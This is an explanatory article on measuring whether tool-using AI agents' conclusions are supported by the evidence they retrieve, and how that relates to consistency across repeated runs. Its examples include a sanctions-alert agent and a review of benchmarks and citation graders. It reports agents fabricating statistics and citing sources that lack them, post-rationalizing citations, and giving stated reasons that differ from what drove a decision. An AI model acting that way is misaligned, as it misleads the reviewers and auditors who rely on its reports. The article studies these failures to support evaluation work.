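# Faithfulness of AI agents to the evidence they cite, and its relation to consistency

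## What it means for an agent to be faithful to evidence, and to be consistent

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to other programs, such as a search engine or a customer database, which it can call before it answers. It looks something up, reads the results and writes a conclusion, usually citing the material it found. The agent is faithful to evidence if that material supports the conclusion, and consistent if it does the same thing when given the same task again. An agent can have either property without the other, though people may mistake consistency for a sign of faithfulness.

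Both properties matter most when someone may later demand an explanation. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) describes a regulator asking a bank why its system flagged a transaction. The bank has to show that the same inputs lead to the same decision, and that the decision was based on what the system retrieved rather than on invented reasons.

### The anatomy of a run

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from input to final output. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and its complete record a "transcript". Other authors use "trajectory" or "episode".

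The model only produces text. To get information, it writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as the name of a company to look up. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This may happen many times or not at all. Then the model writes its final output, which may contain a decision, the reasons for it, and citations to particular results. The run's path is its sequence of tool calls.

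Suppose a bank's agent receives an alert about a payment to a firm named Orlin Trading and must dismiss, investigate or escalate it. The agent first calls a sanctions-list tool with the argument "Orlin Trading". The tool returns a match score of 0.42 and the bank's threshold for concern, 0.80. The agent then calls a customer-profile tool with the payer's account number, which returns a low risk rating. In its final output, the agent dismisses the alert and gives two reasons: the match score is below the threshold, citing the sanctions result, and the payer has a low risk rating, citing the profile.

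A match score measures how alike two names are, so a low score doesn't establish who the payee is. OFAC, the Treasury office that keeps the US sanctions lists, calculates its own score from the sound and characters of the names, with 100 as an exact match. (The example uses a scale from 0 to 1.) In guidance from 2014, OFAC declined to recommend a threshold and left users to set their own according to their risk assessments. The decision depends on the claim that the score is below the threshold, which a reader can check by comparing the two numbers.

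### Support, citation and use

Evidence support is the share of an output's checkable claims that the evidence retrieved in that run supports. The output above makes two such claims, and the tool results support both. If the agent had written that the score was above the threshold, support would have dropped to one half. All claims count equally, so an agent can make a bad decision and still score well by adding accurate but trivial claims. Khatchadourian calls this property evidence-conditioned faithfulness and states explicitly that it measures alignment with retrieved material, not truth. A support grader judges whether evidence supports a claim, and can be a fixed rule, another model or a person.

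The evidence must be about the thing the agent acts on, and the agent must have it before acting. In the payment example, a score of 0.42 returned for another company would not be evidence about Orlin Trading. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the case of an agent that must refund a duplicate charge. If it reads the amount $49.99 from one charge, it has not established the amount of a second charge, even if the two are equal. An agent may also refund the correct charge without having checked that it was a duplicate. The result is right, but the action lacked support when the agent took it.

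Citation support is narrower, and means that the particular source attached to a claim supports that claim. If the agent states correctly that the score is below the threshold but cites the customer profile, the claim has evidence support but lacks citation support. A claim can also have citation support without evidence support, as when a model recalls a real regulation from its training and cites it accurately without having opened it during the run.

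Neither property shows whether the evidence affected the output, which is a further property called evidence use. The agent might have written "below the threshold" whatever the tool returned, because most alerts are false alarms. Lin and colleagues point out that the record of a run shows what information was available and what the agent did, but neither establishes what the model relied on. The way to test evidence use is to change the evidence and see whether the output changes. If the tool's score is changed from 0.42 to 0.91 and the agent still reports a score below the threshold, its earlier answer did not depend on the score, even though the score fully supported it.

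*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve documents and answer from them. A model asked for the capital of Germany may already know the answer, write "Berlin", and then look for a document to cite. The citation is correct but misrepresents where the answer came from, which the paper calls post-rationalization. A citation is faithful, in the paper's terms, only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

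Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that copying words from a model's answer into another document can move the citation to that document. A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. This method moved between 9% and 15% of the tested citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and about 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, but they used a larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. The test shows that the model often places citations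 by matching words, but not that the answer ignored the retrieved text, since only the citation moved.

Another method is to check whether the tool's result appears in the final answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) had tools return values that contradict what a model would probably guess from memory, so if such a value appeared in the answer, it almost certainly came from the tool. Across 19 models, the share of these tasks on which the model called the tool but left out its result ranged from under 1% to 30%. In 18 of the 19, however, the more common failure was never making a valid call, which left the agent with no evidence to be faithful to.

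### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is how much repeated runs on the same input agree. Many papers call it determinism. Changing the model, prompt or provider may change behaviour, so a measurement applies only to one configuration, which is a model with its prompt, tools, provider and settings, as tested on one task.

Runs can be consistent in their final answer or label, which is called decision agreement, or in the tool calls that led to it, which is called path agreement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind, consistency in cost and time, and notes that varying paths complicate compliance audits even when the outcome is stable. The paper separates all of these from accuracy, which is the match between an output and a reference answer, whatever evidence the agent had, so an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent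 by its definition.

How much two paths appear to agree depends on how much of each is recorded. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same data-quality problem three times, calling the same four tools in the same order and escalating the problem each time. The three runs look identical if only the tool names are compared. But in the first run, the agent searched the history of past fixes with a different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry recording fifty earlier cases that had ended in escalation. If all three outputs had included the sentence "similar cases were escalated before", the search results would have supported it in the last two runs but not in the first.

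An agent's action can be wrong even when its reasoning is faithful to the evidence, or correct when its reasoning is weakly grounded. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports both cases in a sample of 100 replies from Marin-8B-Instruct, a small language model. In 70% of the replies, the action was correct and the reasoning was traceable to the evidence. In 19%, the reasoning was faithful to the evidence but the action was wrong, and in another 8% the action was correct but the grounding was weak. Roughly one in five well-grounded replies therefore had a wrong action, which is a large share, though the sample is small and covers one model.

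### Five agents and one alert

The payment alert can illustrate how these properties differ. Suppose five agents each review it ten times, and a compliance officer with the full file would dismiss it in every case except the last, where the tool's data are wrong.

| Agent | Path over ten runs | Final output over ten runs | Does the evidence support the threshold claim? | Accurate decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
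| Consistent and supported | Same two calls | "Below threshold, dismiss" every time | Yes | Yes |
| Consistent and unsupported | Same two calls | "Above threshold, escalate" every time | No | No |
| Inconsistent path, supported | Order varies; some runs add a third call | "Below threshold, dismiss" every time | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistent and unsupported | Varies, often without the sanctions check | Six dismissals without a sanctions result, four escalations for a score "above threshold" | No | In six runs |
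| Supported by wrong data | Same two calls | "Below threshold, dismiss" every time | Yes | No |

The agent that reports "above threshold" every time follows the same path, makes the same decision and uses the same wording in all ten runs, but its report is wrong because 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.80. This is a consistent error, meaning the same wrong or unsupported output on most or all runs. A reviewer who only compared the runs with each other would not detect it. *DFAH-Bench* raises the same possibility for financial agents in general, since an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact each time.

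By contrast, the agent whose path varies is still faithful to the evidence. It sometimes reads the customer profile first and sometimes also asks for a risk score, but in every run it retrieves the sanctions result and reports it correctly. Lin and colleagues accept different routes in their scoring, provided the agent has the required evidence before it acts. An auditor may still dislike the variation for reasons of cost or traceability, but it doesn't weaken the support for the claim.

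In the fourth row, the agent sometimes skips the sanctions check and dismisses the alert anyway, saying the score is "below threshold" when it has no score. Six of its decisions are still accurate because dismissal happens to be right, so a benchmark that graded only decisions would give it 60%.

For the last row, suppose that the tool searched an out-of-date list and that a current one would have returned 0.93. The agent faithfully reports what the tool returned, and the bank lets through a payment it should have stopped. Wallat and colleagues similarly point out that a wrong answer can correctly cite a document that contains false information. In both cases the fault is in the data, and a more faithful agent would not fix it. The agent that always reports "above threshold" would be accurate in this case, but what it retrieved would still not support its report.

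### Other things called faithfulness

The word "faithfulness" has several other uses in the literature, and a result about one of them need not carry over to evidence support.

In research on model reasoning, faithfulness usually means that the reasoning a model writes down reflects the computation that produced its answer. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant features of a prompt influenced models that never mentioned them in their explanations. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) raises the same concern about agents, whose plans and stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications after the fact. Suppose the payment agent writes that it compared the score of 0.42 with the threshold of 0.80, but it actually based its decision on the small size of the payment. Its account of its reasoning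 is unfaithful, but its claim that the score is below the threshold still has full evidence support, because support depends only on the claim and the tool result.

Wang studies whether agents act on the reasoning they state. He had language models play poker and examined the step from reasoning to decision separately from the step from stated decision to action. The second step was reliable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its decision explicitly, it did something else in only 0.7% of cases. The first step was weaker. In one hand, the model put its chance of winning at 42%, well above the 16.7% it needed, restated a rule that required a raise, and then only called. A payment agent would fail similarly if it correctly reported that an alert was below the threshold, added that such alerts should be dismissed, and then escalated it. The evidence would support the agent's claims, but its decision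 would contradict them.

*DFAH-Bench* uses "faithfulness" in a third sense, to mean how well a replay reproduces the recorded path of an earlier run. This is much closer to path agreement than to evidence support, and an agent that repeats a mistaken path exactly scores well on it. DFAH stands for "Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness" in both of Khatchadourian's papers, but in *Replayable Financial Agents* "faithfulness" meant support from retrieved evidence, so a reader who applies one paper's definition to the other will misread the results.

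### Why agreement is an attractive substitute

Agreement is easy to measure. To check whether ten runs of the payment agent reach the same decision, a program compares ten labels. The bank pays for the extra runs but needs no reference answer and no judgement about content. To measure evidence support, someone has to break each output into claims, find the tool results that bear on each claim, and decide whether they support it. Ten short outputs about a single alert require twenty judgements, and a research agent's long reports will require far more.

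Developers already use agreement as a stand-in for things that are harder to observe. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, lists systems that use agreement between samples to decide whether to try again, pass the question to a larger model or decline to answer. One earlier method treats disagreement between samples as a sign of hallucination, without using a reference text. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, describes the intuition behind this as pervasive: people trust an answer that a model returns many times and treat scattered answers as guesses. Ding also cautions that a model may repeat an answer because it is certain or because every sample reflects the same misconception. Both papers test agreement against accuracy, but neither measures whether the evidence supports the answers.

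Consistency might be a sign of faithfulness, because an agent that reads its evidence carefully should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, whereas one that makes things up might make up something different each time. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness, but cautioned that differences in task, agent design and provider might account for it. If the relation were dependable, a bank could compare runs automatically and have people review only the cases where they differ. But reviewers would then never see a case where the agent reports "above threshold" in all ten runs, even if the evidence didn't support that conclusion.

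## How evidence support is measured

Written as a formula, the score for a run is:

evidence support = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

Khatchadourian includes the rule for judging support in the formula because the fraction is meaningless without it. Users of the formula have to decide how to extract claims, how closely numbers must match, whether several pieces of evidence can support a claim together, and how to treat claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Two teams that decide differently can give the same run different scores without either making a mistake.

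### What the fraction leaves open

Suppose the payment agent writes: "The match score is below the threshold, the payer has a low risk rating and the account is ten years old." The customer profile gives the account's age as two years. A grader that splits the sentence into three claims scores it two thirds. A grader that judges the sentence as a whole must score it 0 or 1, and may well score it 1. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this failure in automatic fact-checking. When the evidence strongly supports two parts of a compound claim, a model that judges the whole claim in one pass can miss that the evidence contradicts the third. Splitting the claim produced the right verdict in the paper's example, which was about degenerating neurons, though splitting too finely added noise. The paper gives two different accounts of how to combine the verdicts on the parts, a majority vote and a rule under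 which one refuted part refutes the whole. A majority vote would repeat the original error, because the two supported parts would outvote the contradicted one.

Splitting a text into separate claims does not reliably help with checking it. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the effect varies with the length of the text and the strength of the model that does the checking. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole to avoid errors from imperfect splitting, and a sentence fails if any part of it fails. Extracting the claims correctly seems to be comparatively easy. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found that 409 were true to the text, 397 were understandable on their own, and the model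 had missed only three claims.

The fraction also doesn't measure what the agent left out. An agent that writes only "The match score is 0.42" gets a perfect score. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which grades generated motor-racing briefings against telemetry, therefore adds a second score for coverage, the share of known facts that the output states correctly. It combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, so an output with perfect support and 20% coverage gets 0.33. Coverage can be measured here because the telemetry supplies a complete list of facts. No such list exists for an agent that searches the web, so someone would have to decide what it should have mentioned.

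A check on reported numbers has to allow for rounding. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traces the numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own result files. It accepts a value from a file if it rounds to the reported number at the reported precision, which allows a difference of up to half a unit in the last reported decimal place. For example, 0.87487 in a file matches a reported entropy of 0.8749. Under this rule, the payment agent could write "0.4" for 0.42 but not "0.5". Rounding can still mislead near a threshold. An agent could round a match score of 0.796 to 0.80 and report that the payee had reached the threshold. The number would pass the check even though the actual score is below the threshold.

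Some claims rest on two sources. If the sanctions tool returned only the score, and a policy document gave the threshold, neither source alone would support the claim that the score is below the threshold. A grader that reads one source at a time would mark the claim as unsupported or, at best, partly supported. A grader that reads both sources together can judge the claim correctly, but it has to compare the score with the threshold itself.

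Sources can also disagree. In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, González and Díaz (2026) asked a retrieval system 25 questions using a collection of five accurate documents and five copies with altered facts. They present four cases in which the system answered correctly although a retrieved passage contradicted the answer. In one, it dated the execution of Louis XVI to 21 January 1793, while another passage gave 28 January. The other three concerned the speed of light, the height of Aconcagua and the usual length of statin treatment. The average relevance score of the retrieved passages was slightly higher (0.884) than in a collection without the altered copies (0.871), so the scores did not reveal the contradictions.

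A grader that looks for any supporting passage would give all four answers full marks. The judge that González and Díaz used also penalises contradiction, and it gave each answer 0.41. This score deserves little weight because nobody had checked the judge against human ratings and the same model wrote the answers. Identical scores for four different conflicts also seem more likely to reflect a tendency of the judge than how well the evidence supports each answer. The cases are still useful because they show that evidence can both support and contradict a claim, which a grader with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" cannot record.

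Finally, an output may contain no claims to check. If the payment agent writes only "Dismiss", the fraction of supported claims is 0 ÷ 0. Khatchadourian recommends reporting such cases as they are instead of giving them a perfect score. If half of an agent's runs end in a bare "Dismiss" and the evidence supports 60% of the claims in each of the others, counting the empty outputs as perfect would raise the agent's average from 60% to 80%.

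### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two scores for citation support as part of the ALCE benchmark. Later benchmarks have adapted these scores.

Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, joined together, fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a statement that passed the recall test. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it.

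Take an invented report on a ferry company. The agent has retrieved the company's 2024 accounts (revenue of €70 million), its 2025 accounts (€84 million), a news article about a new route to Gdańsk, and a page of company history. It writes four sentences:

| Statement | Sources cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose by 20% in 2025. | 2025 accounts, 2024 accounts | 1 | 1, 1 |
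| A route to Gdańsk opened in March 2025. | News article, company history | 1 | 1, 0 |
| The route carried 90,000 passengers in its first year. | News article | 0 | 0 |
| The company dates from 1962. | None | 0 | None to count |

Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50, and citation precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60. Both sets of accounts count toward precision because the growth figure needs the two together. The company history doesn't count for the second sentence because the news article is enough without it. The third sentence fails, and its citation doesn't count, because the article gives no passenger numbers. The fourth sentence fails only because it has no citation. The agent had retrieved the company history, which gives the founding date, so evidence support for the report is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, higher than its citation recall.

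Other benchmarks use the same names for different calculations. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To stay within budget, they judged only the first passage each sentence cited. Under those rules, the revenue claim would probably earn 0.5, since the 2025 accounts supply half of the comparison. The passenger figure might also earn 0.5, since the article confirms that the route exists. A true claim that needs two sources would then score the same as one with an invented number.

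Citation scores are also easy to inflate. Gao and colleagues point out that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

### Fixed rules as graders

The way of grading support that takes the least computation is to compare the words in a claim with those in the evidence. In January 2026, Khatchadourian counted a claim as supported if its token (roughly, word) overlap with the evidence was at least 0.6, its named entities matched, and its numbers fell within a tolerance. On 100 samples, this rule matched human judgments 89% of the time.

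Suppose the evidence reads "The match score of 0.42 for Orlin Trading is below the limit of 0.80", and the agent writes "The match score of 0.42 for Orlin Trading is above the limit of 0.80". Thirteen of the claim's fourteen words appear in the evidence (an overlap of 0.93), and the company and both numbers match, so the rule passes the claim even though it contradicts the evidence. A fair paraphrase, "The payee is not a close match", fails because it shares only three of its seven words with the evidence. The later version of the paper warns of both problems and presents the support score as a target, not a validated grader.

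This error is particularly bad when comparing support with consistency. The agent that reports "above threshold" in all ten runs would get the full support score for that claim each time, and would then count as both consistent and faithful.

The 89% agreement comes from only 100 samples, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 81% to 94%. A grader that marked every claim as supported would also have scored 89% if 89 of the claims were supported. Many studies therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

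Rules that also check a number's context work better, though they have drawbacks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did occur in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the value accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. It repeats the comparison with ten nearby false values, and certifies the number only if the real value fits its context better than all of them. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the result.

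People judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers to be correctly traced, but the checker certified only 23% of the claims, and people could trace most of the rest. A negative verdict therefore means only "not verified". A user who read it as "false" would reject more sound claims than unsound ones. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, recovered more of the traceable numbers from the same evidence, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

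### Models as graders

An entailment model predicts whether one text implies another, so in principle it can detect when a source says "above" and the statement citing it says "below". The model Gao and colleagues used in 2023 agreed with people on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. It returned only yes or no, so their precision score could not credit a citation that only partly supported a statement.

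More recent studies usually use a general language model to judge support, and how well this works varies widely. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained assessors on thousands of answer sentences and found exact agreement only slightly more than half the time. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts and a model grade the same claims in scientific reports and found moderate agreement. Four other papers from 2026 report much more encouraging results. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* tested yes-or-no verdicts on whether sources support a claim. *Verified Misguidance* used a model to classify how citations fail, *Peerify* automatically labelled claims from peer reviews, and *Verifiable by Construction* paired clinical claims with verbatim quotations.

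| Study | Judge | What it judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage, three labels | 56% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claims and citations in scientific reports | 69% on recall, 75% on precision |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Three recent models | 101 claims, two labels | 90.1% to 95.0% |
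| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | 200 samples for each of five questions | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *Peerify* | Automatic labelling | 300 claims, four labels | 90.3%, kappa 0.87 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70 pairs of claim and quotation, three labels | 91.4% and 88.6%, kappa 0.86 and 0.81 |

The material being checked probably matters more than the model. GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, does well in this table and GPT-4o does badly, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Checking a claim against one quotation is easier than checking a sentence from a long report against a passage that covers only part of it. Partial support causes much of the difficulty. In *Peerify*, the boundaries of partial support differed slightly between people's labels and the automatic ones, and human annotators needed discussion to settle them. In *Verifiable by Construction*,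 13 of the judge's 14 disagreements with the two annotators were between neighbouring labels, such as full and partial support.

The direction of the error also varies. Hwang and colleagues found that their judge was usually more lenient than the experts, and GPT-4o returned "no support" about half as often as the assessors did (1,211 times against 2,338). But in all 14 disagreements over clinical claims, the model was stricter. A study that corrects for leniency without checking that its judge is lenient could make its scores less accurate.

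Assessors' mistakes also cause some of the disagreements. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 pairs, who agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessor (0.07). In a separate part of the study, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and they matched it exactly 72% of the time. The label may have helped them notice things they would have missed, or it may only have swayed them.

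### People as the reference

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* reports that two human annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. On a later sample, the three models agreed with one of those annotators more often than that. When agreement is already this high, further gains may only mean that a model has learned one annotator's habits.

People do much worse on harder material. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports in their own fields, which included hidden claims with known answers. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained an error, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 80%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists ruled on challenges from models, which had to present their evidence, instead of labelling claims from scratch. The specialists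 were checking claims against the wider literature, which is harder than checking them against what an agent retrieved, so the 60.8% does not measure how accurately people judge evidence support.

People also tend to forgive isolated errors. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The human labels often followed the average of a model's sentence-by-sentence verdicts more closely than this strict rule. This was true for all five models tested on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. In some summaries that people had labelled faithful, all five models judged the same sentence unsupported. A manual review of 78 such sentences found that 61 were indeed unsupported. A grader that agrees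 with labels of this kind may be just as lenient, which is a good reason to collect human judgements claim by claim.

Checking evidence support by hand takes time. Two annotators each checked about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 runs of research agents for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026). They agreed well (kappa 0.83), but a single pass through the material took 25 to 50 hours. At that rate, one person would need 12 to 25 hours to grade ten repeated runs of one task.

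### Finding where support is lost

A single score for a final report doesn't show where an error came from. Many research agents are chains of several agents, in which a searcher retrieves and condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checks each agent's output against the inputs that agent received. The paper applies this method to Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which were the top three open-source systems on a leaderboard for research agents in May 2026.

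The test takes one sentence that a component wrote and stops at the first failure. A language model, GPT-5 mini, makes the judgements:

1. It collects every passage in the component's inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages together do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside passages that carry no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
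3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is insufficient citations.

Only the first of these errors is a failure of evidence support when judged against what the component received. The other three are failures of citation. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator produced uncited output when it paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the note's citation. In another run, the researcher gave insufficient citations for its statement that PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. It cited a press release that gave the investment but not the percentage, which came from two other documents that the researcher had read but did not cite.

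To validate the method, Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third person settled disagreements. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.71. The automatic verdict matched the settled label exactly in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62, but with only 50 sentences the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. Small differences between components are therefore unreliable, though many of the differences were large. The next table gives the share of sampled outputs that contained a mistake, based on 20 research questions and up to ten samples per component on each question.

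| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher: written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | No such component | No such component |
| Reporter (drafts chapters) | No such component | 61.6% | No such component |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that handled a single document had the lowest mistake rates. In MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, each of the searcher's summaries covers one page. In AI-Q, each summary merges all the pages returned for a query, and the mistake rate was far higher. The kind of mistake also varied by stage. Hallucinations made up 79% of the AI-Q researcher's mistakes but only 31% of the AI-Q orchestrator's and none of the MS-Agent orchestrator's. This may be because both systems run the orchestrator on a stronger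 model than the researcher. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and most mistakes at every stage were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues note that they did not swap the models to test whether model strength explains the difference.

They then traced errors back from the finished reports, where citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed, they first tested the component that wrote it. If that component had made a mistake, they attributed the error to it. If not, they followed the supporting passages back to the component that had produced them and repeated the test until they found a mistake or reached a source page. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator, 14.8% from the researcher and 0.4% from the searcher. In MS-Agent, 52.6% came from the orchestrator and the rest from the reporter. In TrajectoryKit,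 all of them came from the orchestrator.

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, but few of the final errors were traced to it, partly because many of its notes never reach the report. The trace also runs backwards and stops at the first mistake, so a sentence that both components got wrong counts against the orchestrator alone. The 84.7% therefore shows that repairing the orchestrator would catch the most errors, but not that the researcher's notes were sound.

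About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors, so its citation recall of 58.7% doesn't mean that it made up the other 41%. In TrajectoryKit's final reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics attributed to sources that didn't contain them.

Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs to AI-Q separately, with 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator the copied snippets, which were the system's most reliable material, instead of the researcher's notes, which were its least reliable. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations. With the first repair, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. With the second, they rose to 69.6% and 91.0%. A separate score for report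 quality barely changed. The standard errors on the recall figures are between three and four points, so the true gain in recall could be much smaller than five points, or even zero. After the second repair, the orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose to 23.0%.

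## How consistency is measured

Measuring consistency means running the same configuration on the same case several times and comparing the records. How disagreement is scored, which parts of the records are compared and how many runs are made can each change the score considerably.

### Agreement and unanimity

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian scores each case by its most common result:

decision agreement = runs with the most common decision ÷ all runs

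path agreement = runs with the most common path ÷ all runs

Suppose the payment agent reviews the Orlin Trading alert ten times, dismissing it nine times and escalating it once. Decision agreement is 0.9. If six runs check the sanctions list before the customer profile and the other four do the reverse, path agreement is 0.6. The two scores are calculated separately, so the run that escalated may be one of the six with the most common path. A configuration's overall score is the average across cases.

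*Replayable Financial Agents* uses a stricter score:

unanimity = cases on which all runs agree ÷ all cases

The alert does not count toward decision unanimity because one run differed. A unanimity of 84% means that all runs agreed on 84% of the cases. It does not measure how close the runs came to agreeing on the other cases.

Another approach is to compare runs in pairs. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If nine runs dismiss the alert and one escalates it, 36 of those pairs agree, which gives a score of 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues use the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed at the task. If dismissal is correct, p is 0.9 and the score is 0.64. The same ten decisions can therefore score 0.9, 0.8, 0.64 or 0, depending on the measure. Only the formula from Rabanser and colleagues would give a perfect score to an agent that failed every time with ten different wrong answers.

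Comparing runs in pairs allows partial credit. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of tool names into another's. Two five-call paths that differ in one call score 0.8, whereas Khatchadourian would count them as different. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding emails and scheduling meetings. The average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, and the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. The argument score also falls when two runs call different tools at the same step, so it partly measures the choice of tools.

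### Levels of comparison

Two runs can match at one level of detail and differ at another. Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels, which the payment agent can illustrate:

| Level | What has to match | A difference it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | One run dismisses the alert and another escalates it |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent called | One run skips the sanctions check |
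| Order of tools | Tool names, order and repetitions | One run reads the customer profile first |
| Arguments | The above, plus the inputs to each call | One run searches for "Orlin Trading" and another for "Orlin Holdings" |
| Results | The above, plus what each call returned | The same search returns 0.42 in one run and 0.93 in another |

The four levels below the decision are nested. If two runs made the same calls with the same arguments, they also called the same tools in the same order, but the reverse may not be true. Exact path agreement therefore cannot rise as the comparison becomes finer.

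Decisions have no such place in the order. The model still has to write its conclusion after the last tool result, and it may write different conclusions after identical paths or the same conclusion after different ones. Khatchadourian found both patterns in 2,957 recorded runs on synthetic compliance alerts and data-quality problems. The following table shows unanimity for some of the configurations:

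| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data quality | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3.3, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the compliance alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same tools in every run of a case but often changed their order or repeated a call. On three alerts, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but did not always reach the same decision. Granite never called a tool, so it scored 100% for consistency at every level without retrieving anything that could support its conclusions.

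When the software running the agent could not find a valid decision in the output, it filled in a default label, and the records don't show where this happened. Some of the agreement between decisions may therefore come from these default labels rather than from the model.

For judging evidence support, the results matter most, because they show whether the runs had the same evidence.

### The number of runs

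Suppose an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently on each run. The chance that k runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. As Khatchadourian points out, this is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The agent is equally consistent in both cases, but eight runs give it more chances to differ.

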